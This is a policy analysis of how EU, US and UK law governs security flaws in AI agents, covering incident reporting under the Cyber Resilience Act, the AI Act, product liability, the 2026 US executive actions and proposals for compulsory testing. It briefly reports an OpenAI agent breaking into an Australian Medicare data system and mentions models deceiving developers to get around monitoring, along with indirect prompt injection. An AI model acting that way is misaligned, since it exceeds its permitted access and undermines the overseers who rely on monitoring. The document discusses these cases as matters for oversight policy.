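According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month. The reports go through a single EU platform to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also tell affected users, but it doesn't have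 to publish the details.

A company is "aware" once it has reached a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. Slow triage can therefore postpone the deadline, although the draft guidance stresses that companies should assess reports promptly. Google left Tracebit's report on Gemini CLI at a low priority for almost a month. No attacks on users through that flaw are known, but the same delay during a real attack would have kept regulators uninformed for most of that time.

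The CRA requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger a report. None of the flaws in the ten-product comparison is known to have been used by attackers, so regulators would have received no reports about them on that ground, even if the duty had applied at the time. After a successful prompt injection, companies may often lack the evidence that would start the reporting period.

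*AI in every product*, a note by the law firm CMS, warns that these duties also fall on businesses that build someone else's model into their own product. It says the risk of indirect prompt injection usually arises in that integration, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

### The AI Act's separate rules for models and systems

The EU's AI Act does not define agents. It regulates the model and the system built around it separately, so an agent's maker and its model supplier can have different duties. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can use the code of practice to show that they have done so. Agents built on these models benefit from these assessments, but the assessments needn't include an attempt to hijack the finished agent.

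The rules for high-risk systems apply to the finished product, but only in certain uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that books its user's holidays generally isn't. These rules are hard to apply to general-purpose agents because their makers cannot foresee every use. Nannini and colleagues argue that makers must either prohibit high-risk uses in the terms of service and block them technically, or design the agent for the strictest category they can foresee.

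Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attack. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the article is broad enough to cover many attacks, but that its list of vulnerabilities is poorly suited to agents. The list concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs, so it doesn't fit cases where someone gets an agent to combine steps that each look harmless. Indirect prompt injection tampers with an input, so it is probably one of the easier agent attacks to bring under the article.

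These rules were due to apply in August 2026. In March, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both supported fixed later dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. As of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

The Commission's action plan of July 2026 moves towards earlier testing. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Commission presents Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the plan aims to evaluate AI's advanced hacking capabilities during development, before attackers can get hold of them. It creates no new legal duties, and the evaluations would measure AI's ability to hack, not an agent's own resistance to attack.

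### Who pays when an agent does damage

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and it explicitly treats software as a product. Unlike the CRA, it also covers software that people use only over the internet.

A maker's responsibility used to depend on the product as it was when first sold. Freshfields explains that this responsibility now lasts as long as the maker can still update the product. A maker that could have supplied a security update and didn't is responsible for the resulting defect. This gives companies a financial reason to deal promptly with reports they have closed as "intended behaviour".

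The directive is less helpful for the most common agent flaws. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal data files, but a privacy breach or a purely financial loss doesn't create liability by itself. Someone could successfully claim if an agent permanently deleted their family photographs, but probably not if it sent copies to a stranger. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a client who loses money because a financial agent relied on stale data, but a claim there seems doubtful because the loss is purely financial.

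The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, is more useful for leaks. It covers web-only agents, lets people claim compensation and requires organisations to notify the regulator of most serious breaches within 72 hours.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place most of the duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In California, they must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and it must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to state how many days those evaluators had.

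SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report events such as a loss of control that injures someone. They may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They would not normally have to report a browser agent that leaks passwords.

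In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian system holding Medicare data, and OpenAI told the Australian government ten to fifteen weeks later. A 15-day deadline would have required a much earlier report, but the law that sets one probably wouldn't have covered this break-in, because it injured nobody. The CRA doesn't obviously cover it either, because its reporting duty concerns attacks on a company's own product.

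Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient after this year's containment failures. Arnold calls for mandatory incident reporting, investigative powers and more visibility into how companies use models internally. A reporting duty would help more than a pre-launch test for models that a company never launches.

### Voluntary access and the events of June 2026

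President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing or clearance requirement. Thirty days would be about four times the seven days that outside testers have typically had.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched one of them, the publicly available Claude Fable 5, three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using that model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

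RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. The company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

Because of these two cases, critics say that licensing now exists in practice. No law requires a company to get a licence, or permission to sell, but a company that has seen a rival lose its best model for 19 days has good reason to get the government's agreement first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary preapproval regime. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework the order called for but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing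 System*. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Just Security, a law and policy site, makes the best case against calling the order itself a licence. It argues that the president can't create a compulsory clearance system without authority from Congress, and that the order cites none, so the courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one. This argument is persuasive about the order, but the pressure on Anthropic came from export controls, which are a separate power.

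Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. It also suggests that the administration may have been less worried about the model than angry with Anthropic, which had tried to limit the military uses of Claude. Outsiders have no published standard they could use to check this, which is a good argument for publishing one.

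The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

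The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards. The commitments are voluntary, and Perplexity, whose Comet browser had some of the longest-running problems, is not among the six. But outside auditors with access to a company's records could find out what published documents omit, such as how long anyone spent attacking the finished agent. Whether the auditors examine agents at all will depend on the standards, which nobody has published yet.

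### Official advice on agents

Government advice on agents has been more specific than the laws. NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both recommend limiting an agent's privileges, but their advice is not binding.

Spain's data protection authority has the most concrete test. Nannini and colleagues describe its February 2026 guidance, which adopts a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: to process untrusted content, to access sensitive data, and to take actions that affect people. The rule builds on Willison's warnings about combining all three and on a version that Meta published in October 2025.

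Under this rule, a signed-in browser agent needs a person watching or approving its work. Claude in Chrome now leaves most approvals to a classifier by default. The classifier is another model, so it does not seem to count as human oversight, however well it performs. The guidance is not law, but companies have more reason to follow it than a general list of good practices, because the authority that wrote it enforces the GDPR in Spain.

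In its *Secure by Design and Default Playbook*, as Freshfields summarises it, ENISA advises makers to record each decision not to fix a flaw, with the reasons, a named owner and a review date. Such a record, made before launch, would show whether Google had assessed Antigravity's data leaks or had only labelled them afterwards.

Britain has advice but no AI law of this kind. Under the government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should test models and systems before release, but the code doesn't specify how long testing should last. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, covering human oversight, disclosure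 of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

In September a parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated AI bill, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. A company launching an agent in Britain in the next year is therefore unlikely to face a new statutory test.

### Should testing be compulsory?

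Anthropic proposed compulsory testing in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company previously supported laws that required only transparency, including SB 53 and RAISE, because nobody yet knew which risks to test for. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to treat frontier models like aircraft, which need official approval before they carry passengers.

Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government inspects. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, and companies would have to report related incidents promptly.

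The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the opposite view in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, which is about government vetting, not Anthropic's plan. It expects better standards to emerge from practice, as companies see what goes wrong and adapt. A licensing system would adapt more slowly and could protect established companies from newcomers who can't afford the process. Anthropic is an established company, so its support for compulsory tests deserves some suspicion on this point. A high computing threshold would spare most small firms but would still burden a new company trying to build a frontier model.

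Developing standards from experience has worked unevenly for agents. It can't work if most companies don't fix reported flaws, and LayerX says five of the six makers of browser agents left them unfixed.

The James Madison Institute, another critic of vetting, is more concerned about political power. A government that controls whether a company may earn revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may say. The events of June support this worry, especially if Transformer is right about the motive. Amodei proposes restricting the power to the four named risks and adding protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That would be better than an unpublished framework, but it depends on officials respecting limits they would have strong reasons to stretch.

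Amodei acknowledges the older objection that regulators often lack the information to make good trade-offs. The objection is somewhat persuasive for prompt injection, because a regulator's pass mark would become outdated as attacks improved.

The proposal would do little to help someone choose an email agent, because it covers models above a computing threshold but not the products built on them. A company could build a badly designed agent on a model that had passed all four tests, or on a smaller model that didn't need them. For installed agents sold in Europe, the CRA addresses this problem more directly by requiring companies to assess the whole product, though it lets them decide how long to spend on the assessment.
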